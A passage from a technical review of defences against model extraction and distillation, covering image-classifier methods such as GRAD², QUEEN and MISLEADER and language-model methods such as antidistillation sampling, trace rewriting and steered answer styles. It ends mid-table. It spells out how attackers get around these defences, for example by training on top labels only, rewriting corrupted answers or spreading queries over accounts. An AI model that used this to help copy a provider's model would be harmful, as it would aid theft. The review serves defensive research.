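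*How to Steer Your Adversary* replaces the angle with a simpler goal. The defender picks a direction $z$ in which to push the clone's parameters and maximises the part of the training step that points that way:

$$\max_{\tilde y}\;\langle u(\tilde y),z\rangle=\max_{\tilde y}\sum_k \tilde y_k\,v_k,\qquad v_k=\langle g_k,z\rangle,$$

under the same budget. Each class now has a fixed value $v_k$, and the best answer moves probability from the classes with the lowest values to the class with the highest. Suppose beagle has 0.70 of the probability and a value of 1, basset hound has 0.25 and a value of −1, and poodle has 0.05 and a value of 3. A budget of 0.4 lets the defence move 0.2, because the change counts once where probability leaves and once where it arrives. The defence takes 0.2 from basset hound and gives it to poodle, which raises the objective by $0.2\times 4=0.8$. *How to Steer Your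 Adversary* proves that this procedure, called gradient redirection, always finds the best permitted answer. Computing all the values $v_k$ takes about as much work as three further runs of the stand-in network, however many classes there are.

The full defence, GRAD², uses the same $z$ for every query, so its pushes add up instead of cancelling out. It also trains the stand-in on the attacker's own queries, which makes the alterations more effective. In the experiments, the defender gets all of these queries in one batch. A real provider would receive them mixed with other users' queries, and would have to either train the stand-in on all the traffic or guess which queries came from the attacker.

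### What the alterations cost users

*How to Steer Your Adversary* also tested GRAD² against its "distribution-aware" attackers, who sent between 30,000 and about 184,000 ImageNet photographs from classes that match the victim model's. This is close to an ID test, but not quite one, because the photographs come from a different collection than the victim's training data.

The next table gives the accuracy of their clones, which were trained on the full probabilities. The middle columns compare three defences at settings that each reduce accuracy for users by one point. The last two columns show GRAD² at settings that change the probabilities by a given total on average.

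| Victim model | No defence | GRAD² | Prediction Poisoning | Adaptive Misinformation | GRAD², change of 0.2 | GRAD², change of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.0% | 83.6% | 87.4% | 89.6% | 89.9% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.5% | 56.6% | 57.0% | 61.8% | 62.3% | 55.9% |
| Birds (CUB200) | 59.7% | 45.9% | 50.4% | 46.2% | 55.4% | 44.4% |

Adaptive Misinformation, which depends on detecting unusual queries, gave little protection on the two CIFAR datasets. On the bird dataset it nearly matched GRAD², and did better when users gave up 2 or 5 points of accuracy. ImageNet's bird photographs may still differ enough from the victim model's own for a detector to distinguish them.

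The last two columns show a drawback that accuracy does not measure. When the probabilities changed by a total of 0.2, the clones lost only 1 to 4 points. Making them lose 7 to 15 points required a total change of about 0.5, which moves a quarter of the probability to other classes. Users' answers change by about as much as attackers', because the defence uses nearly its whole budget on almost every query.

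This matters to customers who need *calibrated* probabilities, meaning that about 90 per cent of the photographs labelled "beagle, 0.90" really show beagles. Suppose an animal shelter accepts the service's answer when the top probability is at least 0.90 and asks a vet otherwise. A change of 0.5 can turn 0.95 beagle into 0.70 beagle. The breed is still right, so measured accuracy stays the same, but the shelter now pays for a vet it did not need. *How to Steer Your Adversary* therefore reports both the loss of accuracy and the change in probabilities. Reverse Sigmoid, an older defence, barely affected users' accuracy but changed the probabilities so much that the paper's comparison omits several of the Reverse Sigmoid results.

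### Why hard labels remove most of the effect

An attacker can discard the altered probabilities and train only on the top class. The defence then works only if it changes the top class, and the budget limits how often it can. An alteration that totals $\varepsilon$ can reduce the gap between the two highest probabilities by at most $\varepsilon$, since lowering the top class and raising its rival both count towards the total. With a budget of 0.5, the defence cannot change the top class when the model gives beagle 0.98 and basset hound 0.01, but it can when the probabilities are 0.70 and 0.25.

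Image classifiers usually give ID images a high top probability, so the defence is least likely to change the top class on ID queries. A larger perturbation budget would not solve this, because if the defence changed the top class on many ID photographs, users would get wrong breeds too. As long as users' accuracy stays high, an ID attacker who keeps only the top class collects labels as accurate as the users', and the lower bound on clone accuracy holds as it would without the defence.

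The experiments fit this account, although most of them used other kinds of query. Orekondy and colleagues tested a variant of Prediction Poisoning that always keeps the top class. In the best case, attackers who used only that class built a clone as accurate as one made from an undefended model. Against the ordinary variant, which may change the top class, the same attackers lost 9 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, a data-free attack using hard labels produced a CIFAR-10 clone with 84.7 per cent accuracy from the undefended model, 84.1 under Prediction Poisoning and 84.3 under gradient redirection.

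*How to Steer Your Adversary* tested attackers who keep only the top class, but gave them unrelated queries. These attackers' clones started worse than clones trained on the altered probabilities but degraded less as the defence became more aggressive. The distribution-aware attackers in the table were not tested with top classes alone, though that combination would be most informative about ID attackers.

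An attacker can always ignore the probabilities and use only the top class, so altering them removes at most the advantage they have over hard labels. That advantage was small in Shafran and colleagues' experiments on in-distribution data, but it may be larger for tasks with many similar classes.

### QUEEN: limiting honest answers about each class

*QUEEN* starts from the observation that some answers help a clone more than others. In a preliminary experiment, classifiers of handwritten digits learned more from typical examples of each digit than from odd ones. The defence therefore treats more typical queries as more *sensitive*, whereas OOD detectors treat typical queries as safe.

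To measure typicality, a small network reduces each image to a point on a plane and keeps images of the same class close together. For each class, the defence stores the centre of the training images and their average distance $\bar d$ from it. A query at distance $s$ from the centre of its predicted class has the sensitivity

$$q=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{erfc}\!\left(\frac{s-\bar d}{\bar d}\right),$$

where erfc is a standard function that falls smoothly from 2 to 0. The sensitivity is 0.92 at the centre and 0.5 at distance $\bar d$.

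The defence then adds up what an account has already received. It treats each sensitive query as a small disc of radius $r$ and the class as a large disc of radius $\bar d$, and estimates how much of the large disc the queries have covered:

$$\text{total}=\frac{r^2}{\bar d^{\,2}}\sum_i q_i^2 .$$

A query very close to an earlier one does not add to the total. When the total for a class passes the threshold, the service starts to return false answers about that class. If $r$ is a twentieth of $\bar d$ and the threshold is 0.2, an account can get unaltered answers for about 94 distinct photographs at the centre of the class or about 320 at its edge.

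The false answers are meant to reverse the clone's training. Suppose the clone currently returns the probabilities $c$ and the true answer is $y$. With the usual loss, training shifts the clone's raw scores in proportion to $y-c$. If the service returns

$$\tilde y=2c-y$$

instead, the shift is $\tilde y-c=-(y-c)$, which is equally large and in the opposite direction. A clone that gives a photograph 0.6 beagle and 0.4 basset hound, when the true answer is 0.9 and 0.1, receives 0.3 and 0.7 and becomes less sure of beagle. If the clone had given 0.4 and 0.6, the formula would produce −0.1 and 1.1, so the defence looks for the valid set of probabilities that points most nearly the same way. It estimates $c$ by averaging several models trained on small parts of the training data. The false answer stays the same once the service has sent it, while the clone keeps changing, so the reversal is exact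 only while the clone resembles this estimate.

For queries outside the large disc, the defence shifts the features towards the most distant class and stops before the top class changes, so the answers have altered probabilities from the first query on. Many ordinary photographs fall outside the disc because its radius is only the average distance. If the points of a class follow a round bell-shaped distribution, 46 per cent of them lie outside.

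In the main test, a KnockoffNets attacker sent 50,000 photographs from TinyImageNet, a collection with 200 kinds of object, to a CIFAR-10 classifier. Without a defence, the clone reached 87.4 per cent accuracy. Under QUEEN it reached 10.00 per cent, while accuracy for users fell from 92.7 to 90.0 per cent. A clone that returns the same class for every image also scores exactly 10 per cent on this test set, so training had probably collapsed. An attacker would notice that at once and try something else. Training on the top class alone brought the clone back to 81.2 per cent, compared with 83.8 per cent for the same attack on the undefended model. Attackers who know the defence and estimate the original probabilities from the altered ones can do better still. The best of them reached 87 per cent against Prediction Poisoning and 84 per cent against QUEEN.

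The theory behind QUEEN gives less protection than it first appears to. One theorem is meant to tell the provider how many sensitive queries it can answer honestly. If the clone's error may differ from its error on the attacker's queries by more than $\gamma$ with probability at most $\delta$, the limit is

$$\frac{1}{2\gamma^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

With $\gamma=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives 184 queries. The inequality behind it shows that this many queries are enough for the two errors to be close, but it does not show that an attacker with fewer must end up with a bad clone. In the earlier example of a hidden weight threshold, ten well-chosen queries located the threshold to within one dog in a thousand, whereas the formula gives 1.8 million for the same precision.

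Another theorem is a true lower bound, on how precisely an attacker can recover the original probabilities. Let $Y$ be the original answers to $M$ queries with $N$ classes, $\tilde Y$ the altered answers, and $R$ any method of recovery. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert R(\tilde Y)-Y\rVert^2\;\ge\;\frac{MN}{2\pi e}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{2}{MN}\,h(Y\mid\tilde Y)\Big),$$

where the conditional entropy $h$ measures how uncertain the original answers remain to someone who has seen the altered ones. The bound does not limit the clone's accuracy. An attacker who recovers 0.75 beagle where the original was 0.95 has made a sizeable error in the probability and still has the right breed.

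In QUEEN's experiments on CIFAR-10, all the attackers took their queries from TinyImageNet, so the experiments do not cover in-distribution (ID) queries, although the threat model allows for them. Against an attacker who sends ID queries, the defence would in effect limit the number of unaltered answers per class. A legitimate user, such as a beagle breeder with hundreds of varied photographs, could exceed that limit, and an attacker could avoid it by spreading queries over several accounts. *QUEEN* leaves the problem of multiple accounts to systems that recognise accounts by their IP addresses.

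### Training a model that is hard to learn from

A provider can also change the model before deployment. In 2021, Ma and co-authors trained what they called a "nasty teacher", a model that learns to classify correctly while pushing its probabilities away from those of an ordinary network for the same task. The correct class usually still gets the highest probability, but the remaining probabilities mislead a student model trained to match them.

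Their students had the teacher's original training data, which in one way made this a harder test of the defence than any with borrowed photographs. But they also had the true labels, so they could have learned the task without a teacher. The experiment therefore shows whether training on the teacher's probabilities harms a student. An extraction attacker with in-distribution photographs but no labels could again keep only the teacher's top class.

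MISLEADER, the defence that Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2025, belongs to the same family and comes with the explicit claim that it needs no OOD assumption. It trains each defended model $D$ against a simulated clone $C$:

$$\min_{D}\;\max_{C}\;\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,\mathcal{L}\big(V(x),D(x)\big)\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \tilde P}\,\mathcal{L}\big(C(x),D(x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term keeps $D$ close to the original model $V$ on users' images and, in practice, also rewards $D$ for matching the true labels. The second term rewards $D$ when the clone fits it badly, while the inner maximisation trains the clone to fit $D$ well.

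The defender does not know the attacker's queries, so $\tilde P$ uses altered copies of the training images instead. The training program crops, flips, rotates and stretches the images, changes their colours, and turns some grey. Cheng and colleagues expect these copies to overlap with what attackers send, whether the attacker borrows images or generates them. An altered photograph of a beagle is still much closer to users' photographs than a generator's output is, so the stand-in queries resemble an ID attacker's queries more than a data-free attacker's.

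For each batch, the simulated clone first takes a few training steps to match $D$'s current answers on the altered images. Then $D$ takes one step that improves its own accuracy and increases the clone's loss. The weight $\lambda$ was between 0.001 and 0.1, so accuracy counted for at least ten times as much as resistance to cloning.

Cheng and colleagues trained a ResNet18, a MobileNetV2 and a DenseNet121 in this way, each with a simulated clone of its own architecture. The deployed service runs all three on every query and returns the average of their probabilities. This mixture of architectures is meant to be hard for a single clone to imitate. In a test with single defended models, clones were most accurate when they shared the defended model's architecture.

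### The stated objective and the one in the program

Cheng and colleagues begin with an objective, given in full at the start of this reference, that penalises agreement between the clone and the *original* model $V$, but the objective they optimise penalises agreement between the clone and the *defended* model $D$. These can favour opposite behaviour. Suppose $D$ labels every cat a beagle, where $V$ would have spread the cats over many breeds. A clone trained on cats would copy $D$ perfectly and have little in common with $V$. This is a success for the defender under the stated objective but a failure under the optimised one.

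On users' photographs, $D$ has to stay close to $V$, so the two objectives nearly coincide there. The defender can then gain only if $D$ is hard to fit. But the simulated clone has the same architecture as $D$ and could in principle match it exactly, which would bring the second term to zero whatever $D$ outputs. During training, the clone lags behind because it gets only a few training steps before $D$ changes again. A real attacker copies a fixed model and can train for as long as necessary. Part of the resistance measured during training may therefore disappear after deployment.

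### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem assumes that the attacker's distribution equals the users', $Q=P$. This is the ID case, so the theorem might seem to support the claim about the OOD assumption. Let $R_{\text{pop}}$ be the best value of the optimised objective on the whole distribution, $R_{\text{emp}}$ its best value on $n$ sample images, and $B$ the largest possible loss. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

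$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{emp}}|\;\le\;2B\,\mathfrak{R}_n+B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_n$ measures how well the models could fit pure noise on $n$ images. The theorem shows that the objective has a similar value on the sample and in the population if $n$ is large and the models are not too flexible. It does not show that this value is good for the defender, since a service with no defence would satisfy the same kind of inequality. With $B=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and 50,000 images, the last term is only about 0.005, but $\mathfrak{R}_n$ can be large for networks able to memorise random labels, and the inequality then barely limits the gap between the sample and population values.

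The second theorem concerns data-free attackers, whose generator produces images from a distribution $P_g$. It compares the clone's loss on users' images with its loss on generated ones:

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,\mathcal{L}\big(V(x),C(x)\big)-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_g}\,\mathcal{L}\big(V(x),C(x)\big)\Big|\;\le\;2\rho\kappa\,W_1(P,P_g).$$

The constants $\rho$ and $\kappa$ limit how steeply the loss and the models can change. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the smallest average distance that images from one distribution must move to turn that distribution into the other. Cheng and colleagues take the theorem as an intuitive reason to use an ensemble, which may drive the generated images further from users' images and so make copying harder.

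The inequality only limits how large the difference can be, so the difference need not grow with the distance between the distributions. If the clone matched $V$ on every possible image, the difference would be zero however far apart the two distributions were. For ID queries the distance is zero, so by the theorem the clone does exactly as well on users' images as on the attacker's own queries, which favours the attacker.

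### Results against data-free attacks

The protected model in the main experiments is a ResNet34 classifier. The next table shows the accuracy of ResNet18 clones made with DFME, a soft-label attack, and with another attack that uses only hard labels. The random, Prediction Poisoning and gradient redirection defences had a perturbation budget of 1.0. ACT fine-tunes the model so that its answers to OOD inputs change as much as possible, and DNF adds uncertainty by letting a network stop early on some queries.

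| Defence | CIFAR-10, soft labels | CIFAR-10, hard labels | CIFAR-100, soft labels | CIFAR-100, hard labels | Victim accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.36% | 84.67% | 58.72% | 72.57% | 94.91% |
| Random perturbation | 84.28% | 84.02% | 41.69% | 72.43% | 93.98% |
| Prediction Poisoning | 78.06% | 84.06% | 38.72% | 71.83% | 94.58% |
| Gradient redirection | 79.33% | 84.28% | 39.07% | 71.89% | 94.65% |
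| MeCo | 51.68% | 76.86% | 29.57% | 59.30% | 94.17% |
| ACT | 46.57% | 73.93% | 23.95% | 55.38% | 94.31% |
| DNF | 53.91% | 76.51% | 18.03% | 52.98% | 94.34% |
| MISLEADER | 40.70% | 71.04% | 15.28% | 55.82% | 95.46% |

Under the soft-label attack on CIFAR-10, MISLEADER reduced the clone's accuracy from 87.36 to 40.70 per cent, 11 points lower than under MeCo. With hard labels, the clone of a model defended by MISLEADER still reached 71.04 per cent.

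An attacker can choose between the two attacks, so the higher figure in each pair is the better measure of protection. By that measure, MISLEADER lowers the best clone's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 16 points, from 87.36 to 71.04 per cent, rather than by 47. On CIFAR-100, the hard-label attack was stronger even without a defence. MISLEADER lowers the best clone's accuracy there from 72.57 to 55.82 per cent, and both ACT and DNF do slightly better.

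On MNIST, MISLEADER reduced the accuracy of a soft-label clone trained on generated images from 98.8 to 11.8 per cent, which is about the accuracy of guessing. Ten times as many queries did not help the attacker. When the attacker used existing images instead, the MNIST clone reached 40.4 per cent. The near-total failure of the first attack therefore has at least as much to do with how its generator searches for useful images as with any property that makes the model impossible to learn.

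The comparison has a weakness that also affects *D-ADD*. The figures for MeCo, random perturbation and the undefended model match, to one decimal place, those that Wang, Shen and colleagues published in 2023. Cheng and colleagues probably reused them, so their own attack on MISLEADER may have been stronger or weaker than the attack on MeCo.

### Results with existing images

Attacks with real images are the more important test of a defence meant to work without the OOD assumption. Cheng and colleagues report them briefly in an appendix. On CIFAR-10, a KnockoffNets attacker's clone reached 85.39 per cent accuracy when the target model was undefended and 54.85 per cent when MISLEADER defended it. MISLEADER reduced the clone's accuracy from 53.04 to 28.76 per cent on CIFAR-100 and from 90.18 to 40.35 per cent on MNIST. The strongest alternative on CIFAR-10, which combined MeCo with the diverse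 ensemble of Kariyappa and colleagues, held the clone to 59.18 per cent.

These results would be impressive if the queries were ID, but there is good reason to doubt that they were. Cheng and colleagues describe the queries as similar to the training data but don't name the dataset. Their figures for the undefended models and the diverse ensemble match those that Kariyappa and colleagues published in 2021, when the attacker sent photographs from other datasets. Either MISLEADER was tested against the same attack, in which case its queries were also OOD, or it was tested against a different one and its figures can't be compared with the others.

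MISLEADER uses no detector and applies the same rule to every query, but this doesn't show that it protects a model against in-distribution (ID) queries. All the experiments whose query source is clear used synthetic images, and a model that is hard to copy from synthetic images can still be easy to copy from real ones.

The experiments also do not show which part of MISLEADER provides the protection. Averaging several networks usually improves accuracy by itself, and Cheng and colleagues attribute the rise from 94.91 to 95.46 per cent to the ensemble. However, the undefended model in the comparison is a single network. A fairer comparison would also include an ordinary ensemble of the same three architectures, trained with $\lambda=0$, which the experiments lack. If clones of that ensemble were as inaccurate as clones of MISLEADER, the penalty term would contribute nothing to the protection.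 If the ensemble itself were more accurate than MISLEADER, the penalty term would be reducing accuracy, which the present comparison cannot show.

The gain in accuracy also helps an ID attacker slightly, because a clone's guaranteed accuracy rises with the accuracy of the model it copies.

### What a real in-distribution test would need

A suitable test could use the same datasets. The experimenter would set aside some of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, say 20,000, train the victim model on the rest, and give the attacker the set-aside images without labels. These images would come from the users' distribution, but the victim model would not have been trained on them. The experimenter could repeat the test with images from a similar collection, such as CINIC-10, which an attacker could obtain more easily.

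The attacker should train one clone on soft labels and another on hard labels, then keep whichever does better on a small labelled test set. The clones should start from weights trained on ImageNet, as a realistic attacker's would. Against MISLEADER, an attacker who knows the defence would also train a clone with each of the service's three architectures and average their answers, as the service does.

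To interpret the result, the experimenter would need to train three more models on the attacker's images: a clone of the undefended model, a clone of the ordinary three-network ensemble, and a model trained on the true labels. The last matters most because it shows how accurate a model the attacker could get by paying people to label the images. If that model reached 90 per cent accuracy and a clone of the defended model reached 89, the defence would barely have hindered the attacker, even if it had worked well against attacks using generated images. If the clone reached only 75 per cent while the defended model stayed accurate for users, the defence would have made an accurate model hard to learn from in-distribution examples.

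Existing results suggest that the first outcome is more likely for hard labels. Oliynyk and colleagues built accurate clones of undefended CIFAR-10 models using only CINIC-10 images and hard labels. MISLEADER's top class is correct for more than 95 per cent of users' images, so an attacker with the same images would probably get labels of similar quality.

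## Experiments on protecting the text that language models return

A defence for an image classifier can't change a correct hard label without giving the user a wrong answer. But a language model may return several hundred words, and many different texts would serve the user equally well. Its provider can therefore look for answers that are useful to readers but poor training material for a clone.

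### Ordinary prompts as attack queries

The breed service is meant for pictures of dogs, so almost everything else is out-of-distribution (OOD). People ask a general-purpose language model for recipes, contracts, homework help and computer code, so few prompts are OOD for it. An attacker can also download prompts that real users wrote. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* took 80 per cent of its attack prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. The rest came from eleven public sets of questions on mathematics, science and general knowledge.

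The benchmark tested PRADA, SEAT and MMD on batches of 50 prompts. SEAT looks for prompts that are too similar to each other, and MMD compares a batch's distribution with that of honest traffic. Each detector had a threshold meant to flag about 5 per cent of honest batches. When the attacker sent 1,000 prompts from the pool, PRADA and SEAT flagged 5 per cent of the batches and MMD flagged none, so no detector did better than chance.

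The detectors did better against QEDKS, an attack that expands three starting questions into 498 questions built from templates and 499 follow-ups. MMD and SEAT flagged every batch, but PRADA still flagged none. The false-alarm rates are very uncertain because they come from only four batches of benign prompts.

MMD and SEAT recognised the way a program had composed the prompts, which an attacker can change. Compared with QEDKS, training on ordinary prompts produced a clone that was 2 points more accurate in one pair of models and 6 points less accurate in another, so avoiding detection may reduce the clone's accuracy.

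### What a clone learns from a long answer

A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. It computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. An attacker who has collected answers $r_i$ to prompts $q_i$ trains the clone $C$ to make every token of every answer probable, given the tokens before it, by reducing

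$$-\sum_i\sum_t \log C\big(r_i^{(t)}\mid q_i,\,r_i^{(<t)}\big).$$

A worked solution of 300 tokens gives the clone 300 training targets, but a user who only wants the result needs just the last few tokens.

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) measured how much a clone learns from the tokens other than the final answer. Their victim model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has 7 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning. The prompts came from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. A clone built from the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 74.9 per cent accuracy after training on full solutions, but 6.1 per cent after training on final answers alone.

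Correct hard labels on in-distribution (ID) queries were enough to build a good clone of an image classifier, but correct final answers were not enough here, even though the attacker's problems resembled the test problems. This doesn't contradict the lower bound on clone accuracy, because that bound is useful only if the attacker has enough queries and can find the best fit. About 5,200 problems were too few for a small model to learn how to solve such problems from the final answers alone. A defence can exploit this by keeping the final answer correct while making the steps poor training material. Such a defence could also work against ID queries, unless the attacker can restore the steps.

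### Choosing tokens that harm the clone

Antidistillation sampling (ADS; Savani et al., 2025) changes which token the victim model picks. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (Fang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes the calculation. The provider keeps a small model with parameters $\theta$ as a stand-in for the clone. It computes once the direction $g$ in which moving $\theta$ would increase the stand-in's loss on held-out answers.

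Training on a token moves the clone's parameters so as to make that token more probable. If this movement points along $g$, the token harms the clone. To estimate the harm from a token $v$, the defence shifts the stand-in a small distance $\eta$ along $g$ both ways and compares the results:

$$\Delta(v)=\frac{\log C_{\theta+\eta g}(v)-\log C_{\theta-\eta g}(v)}{2\eta}.$$

It then draws the next token with probability proportional to $V(v)\,e^{\lambda\Delta(v)}$, where $V(v)$ is the victim model's probability for token $v$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the victim model gives "so" a probability of 0.6 and "now" 0.4, and $\lambda\Delta$ is 0 for "so" and 1 for "now". The probability of "now" rises to 0.64.

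Gradient redirection values each class by the same quantity, where $g$ is the direction in which it pushes the clone. But an attacker of an image classifier can ignore the altered probabilities and use only the top class, which isn't possible for someone who receives text sampled from them.

DOGe, also from 2025, changes the model instead of how tokens are sampled. It fine-tunes only the victim model's last layer, which produces the raw token scores. Training rewards both correct output and a large Kullback–Leibler divergence between the victim model's token probabilities and those of a stand-in clone. This goal is less direct than that of ADS, because text that differs from what the stand-in would currently write does not necessarily harm a clone trained on it. Attackers copy a model because its answers differ from their own model's.

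ADS also needs two extra runs of the stand-in for each token. DOGe adds almost no computation after training, but a provider who wants a stronger or weaker defence has to retrain the layer.

ADS and DOGe can both damage the text that users read. Ma and colleagues reproduced the two methods and had a language model rate 150 answers to competition maths problems from 1 to 5 for coherence, naturalness and readability. Undefended answers averaged 4.0, compared with 2.7 under ADS and 2.4 under DOGe. DOGe's output soon turned into long runs of repeated phrases. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) also reproduced both methods in *Antidistillation is Cheap* and found nonsensical tokens and stray translated words. Both teams were proposing rival defences and chose the settings for ADS and DOGe themselves, but they found similar faults.

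### Rewriting the finished answer

Ma and colleagues give the victim model's finished response to a second model, which rewrites the reasoning and keeps the final answer, so the victim model itself is unchanged. Their simplest instruction to the second model is to make the reasoning unhelpful for distillation.

Ma and colleagues found a stronger instruction by automated search. In each of five rounds, a language model proposed three new instructions, and the search added three variations on the best one so far. To score an instruction, they applied it to solutions of 100 GSM8K problems, trained three stand-in clones on the results and measured how far the clones' accuracy fell. The winning instruction asks for obscure, formal and densely technical language that a non-specialist would struggle to follow. They also tried altering tokens directly to raise a stand-in's loss, but this harmed clones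 less.

The next table gives clone accuracy with the winning instruction. MATH is a set of competition problems.

| Clone's starting model and task | Full solutions | Rewritten solutions | Final answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 30.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 57.7% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 74.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH | 8.2% | 5.3% | 6.5% |
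| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 15.4% | 8.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 44.2% | 13.7% | 10.4% |

On GSM8K, the rewritten solutions were almost as useless for training as bare answers. The largest fall, 61 points to 13.6 per cent, overstates what the attacker loses, because an attacker who tested that clone on a few problems would discard it and train on public solutions instead. Fang and colleagues trained the same Qwen2.5-1.5B model on the solutions that come with GSM8K, and it reached 58.8 per cent on a slightly different version of the test. This attacker would still lose about 16 points, and the loss could be larger for skills that no public dataset teaches.

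The victim model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 88.8 to 91.6 per cent because the rewriter corrected some of its mistakes. The rewriter had 120 billion parameters and the victim model had 7 billion. A company protecting its best model has no stronger model to use as a rewriter. With a 7-billion-parameter rewriter, the Llama-3.2-3B clone's accuracy fell from 57.7 to 30.2 per cent, while the victim model's fell by less than a point. When the rewriter and the victim model both had 120 billion parameters, the clone's accuracy fell from 54.5 to 19.9 per cent and the victim model again lost almost no accuracy. The defence therefore works without a stronger rewriter, but the provider has to run a second large model for every answer.

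Technical language alone does not explain the effect. When Ma and colleagues told the victim model to solve the problems in technical language from the start, clones stayed within 3 points of the undefended result. The rewriter may also drop or merge steps, and checking the accuracy of the final answer would not detect this.

Final-answer accuracy also doesn't measure all of the harm to users. The language model rated the answers' readability at 3.7, down from 4.0, but no people rated them. A child who asks for help with a word problem wants the explanation, and the winning instruction is to make it hard for such a reader to follow.

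Two adaptive attackers tried to recover the lost accuracy. One paraphrased the rewritten solutions with a small model called Parrot, and the other gave extra weight to the most informative steps during training. Both trained worse clones than an attacker who used the rewritten text unchanged. Neither used a strong language model to turn the solutions back into plain steps.

### Removing information from token probabilities

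An interface that returns raw scores or probabilities along with the text gives a clone more to learn from, as soft labels do for images. For example, a model may continue both a question about capitals and a sentence about flights from London with "Paris", but the runner-up tokens will differ, and a clone can learn from the difference.

Fang and colleagues measure this extra material with *conditional mutual information*. Let $X$ be the text so far, $Y$ the true next token and $Z$ the victim model's raw scores. Then

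$$I(X;Z\mid Y)=H(X\mid Y)-H(X\mid Z,Y),$$

where the entropy $H$ measures uncertainty. The quantity is the amount that the scores reveal about the text to someone who already knows the next token. If the scores reveal only the token itself, it is zero.

The defence multiplies the scores $Z$ by a learned matrix $M$ and returns $Z'=MZ$ to users. Fang and colleagues prove that this cannot increase the conditional mutual information, but they don't prove that it reduces it. If $M$ is invertible, anyone who knew it could recover $Z$ exactly, so the information stays the same. Training starts from the identity matrix, which leaves the scores unchanged, and the proof doesn't rule out $M$ remaining invertible.

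Any protection beyond that has to come from the way $M$ is trained. The training loss is

$$-\log(\text{probability of the true token})+\lambda\,\cos(g,g'),$$

where $g$ and $g'$ are now the training steps that a stand-in clone would take with the original and the altered scores. As in Prediction Poisoning, the aim is to turn the clone's training away from its proper direction. The cosine fell from 1 to about −0.2 during training, an angle of about 102 degrees.

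Fang and colleagues used four methods to train clones on both the correct solutions and the victim model's scores. On GSM8K, a Qwen2.5-1.5B clone reached 58.8 per cent when trained on the solutions alone. With the best method, adding the original scores raised this to 63.8 per cent, but adding the altered scores gave 58.5 per cent, so the defence removed the whole benefit of the scores. A larger clone, Qwen2.5-3B, kept more than half of the benefit, reaching 68.4 per cent with solutions alone, 74.1 with the original scores and 71.7 with the altered ones. On 500 MATH problems, both clones did worse with the altered scores than with solutions alone, and the victim model's accuracy fell from 53.8 to 50.4 per cent.

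An attacker can ignore the scores if they are harmful, so this defence removes at most the advantage of scores over text. A provider could also remove that advantage by returning only text. The matrix is therefore useful mainly to providers whose customers need the probabilities, but those customers receive altered ones.

### Corrupting the style of answers to suspects

Ngo and Chattopadhyay defend the victim model without the stand-in clone or the second model, by changing its internal values as it writes so that its answers take on one of four unhelpful styles. *Scratchpad* answers read like informal thinking aloud, *distractor* answers turn to an irrelevant problem before returning to the original one, *dead-end* answers start with a wrong approach and then correct it, and *jargon* answers use dense technical language.

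To prepare a style, they collected ordinary and styled answers to the same 200 problems and averaged the model's internal values at one layer over each set. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is the steering vector $\hat v$. While the model writes, the defence replaces the layer's values $x$ for each token with

$$x+\alpha\,\lVert x\rVert\,\hat v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. This takes little extra computation. A secret key and details of the request determine the style, so an attacker who repeats a prompt may get a different one.

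The victim model was Gemma 3 12B. With the four styles in equal shares, Ngo and Chattopadhyay report that accuracy on GSM8K fell by 9 to just over 11 per cent for three of four clones, and by about 6 to 7 per cent for the strongest, Qwen3-8B. Using only the distractor style cut the accuracy of a Qwen2.5-3B clone by up to 32 per cent. The victim model's own accuracy changed little, and the clones' accuracy fell much less on multiple-choice questions.

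The defence gives altered answers only to suspected attackers, so it still depends on telling attackers from users. Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume that a separate detector does this, and they don't build or test one. To imitate an imperfect detector, they altered only part of the training answers. Clones were clearly harmed when at least 75 per cent of the answers were altered, but at 50 per cent or less they were about as accurate as without the defence. Detectors that flag at most 5 per cent of batches of ordinary prompts would therefore leave an attacker who sends such prompts almost unaffected. The provider would need other signs, such as an account's volume of queries.

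Ngo and Chattopadhyay also tested the attacker that Ma and colleagues left out. Paraphrasing the answers with DIPPER, an older and more limited rewriting model, did not improve the clones. But the answers became good training material again when Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct rewrote them in plain, direct language and removed the digressions. The attacker did not need to know which styles the provider used.

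This is a serious weakness, but the test favored the attacker. The rewriting model had more parameters than the victim model, so the attacker might have learned as much by copying the rewriter. Someone extracting a frontier model would have to rewrite its answers with a weaker model, which could introduce mistakes. Since rewriting worked against the jargon style, it may also work against Ma and colleagues' technical rewriting, though nobody has shown this.

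### DistillGuard and the cost to users

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine cheaper measures that a provider might try first, measuring both the harm to users and the effect on the clone. The victim model, Qwen3-14B, answered 3,000 maths prompts, 3,000 programming prompts and 4,000 open-ended ones. Every clone started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained on the answers exactly as the service returned them.

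In some experiments, a separate model paraphrased the answers at three strengths. In others, the service replaced a share of the answers with convincing wrong ones, cut answers off after a set number of tokens, or removed the reasoning. The last column of the table gives the average drop in the victim model's own scores on the same three tests, as a share of its scores without a defense.

| Defence | Clone, maths | Clone, programming | Clone, conversation (1–10) | Loss to users |
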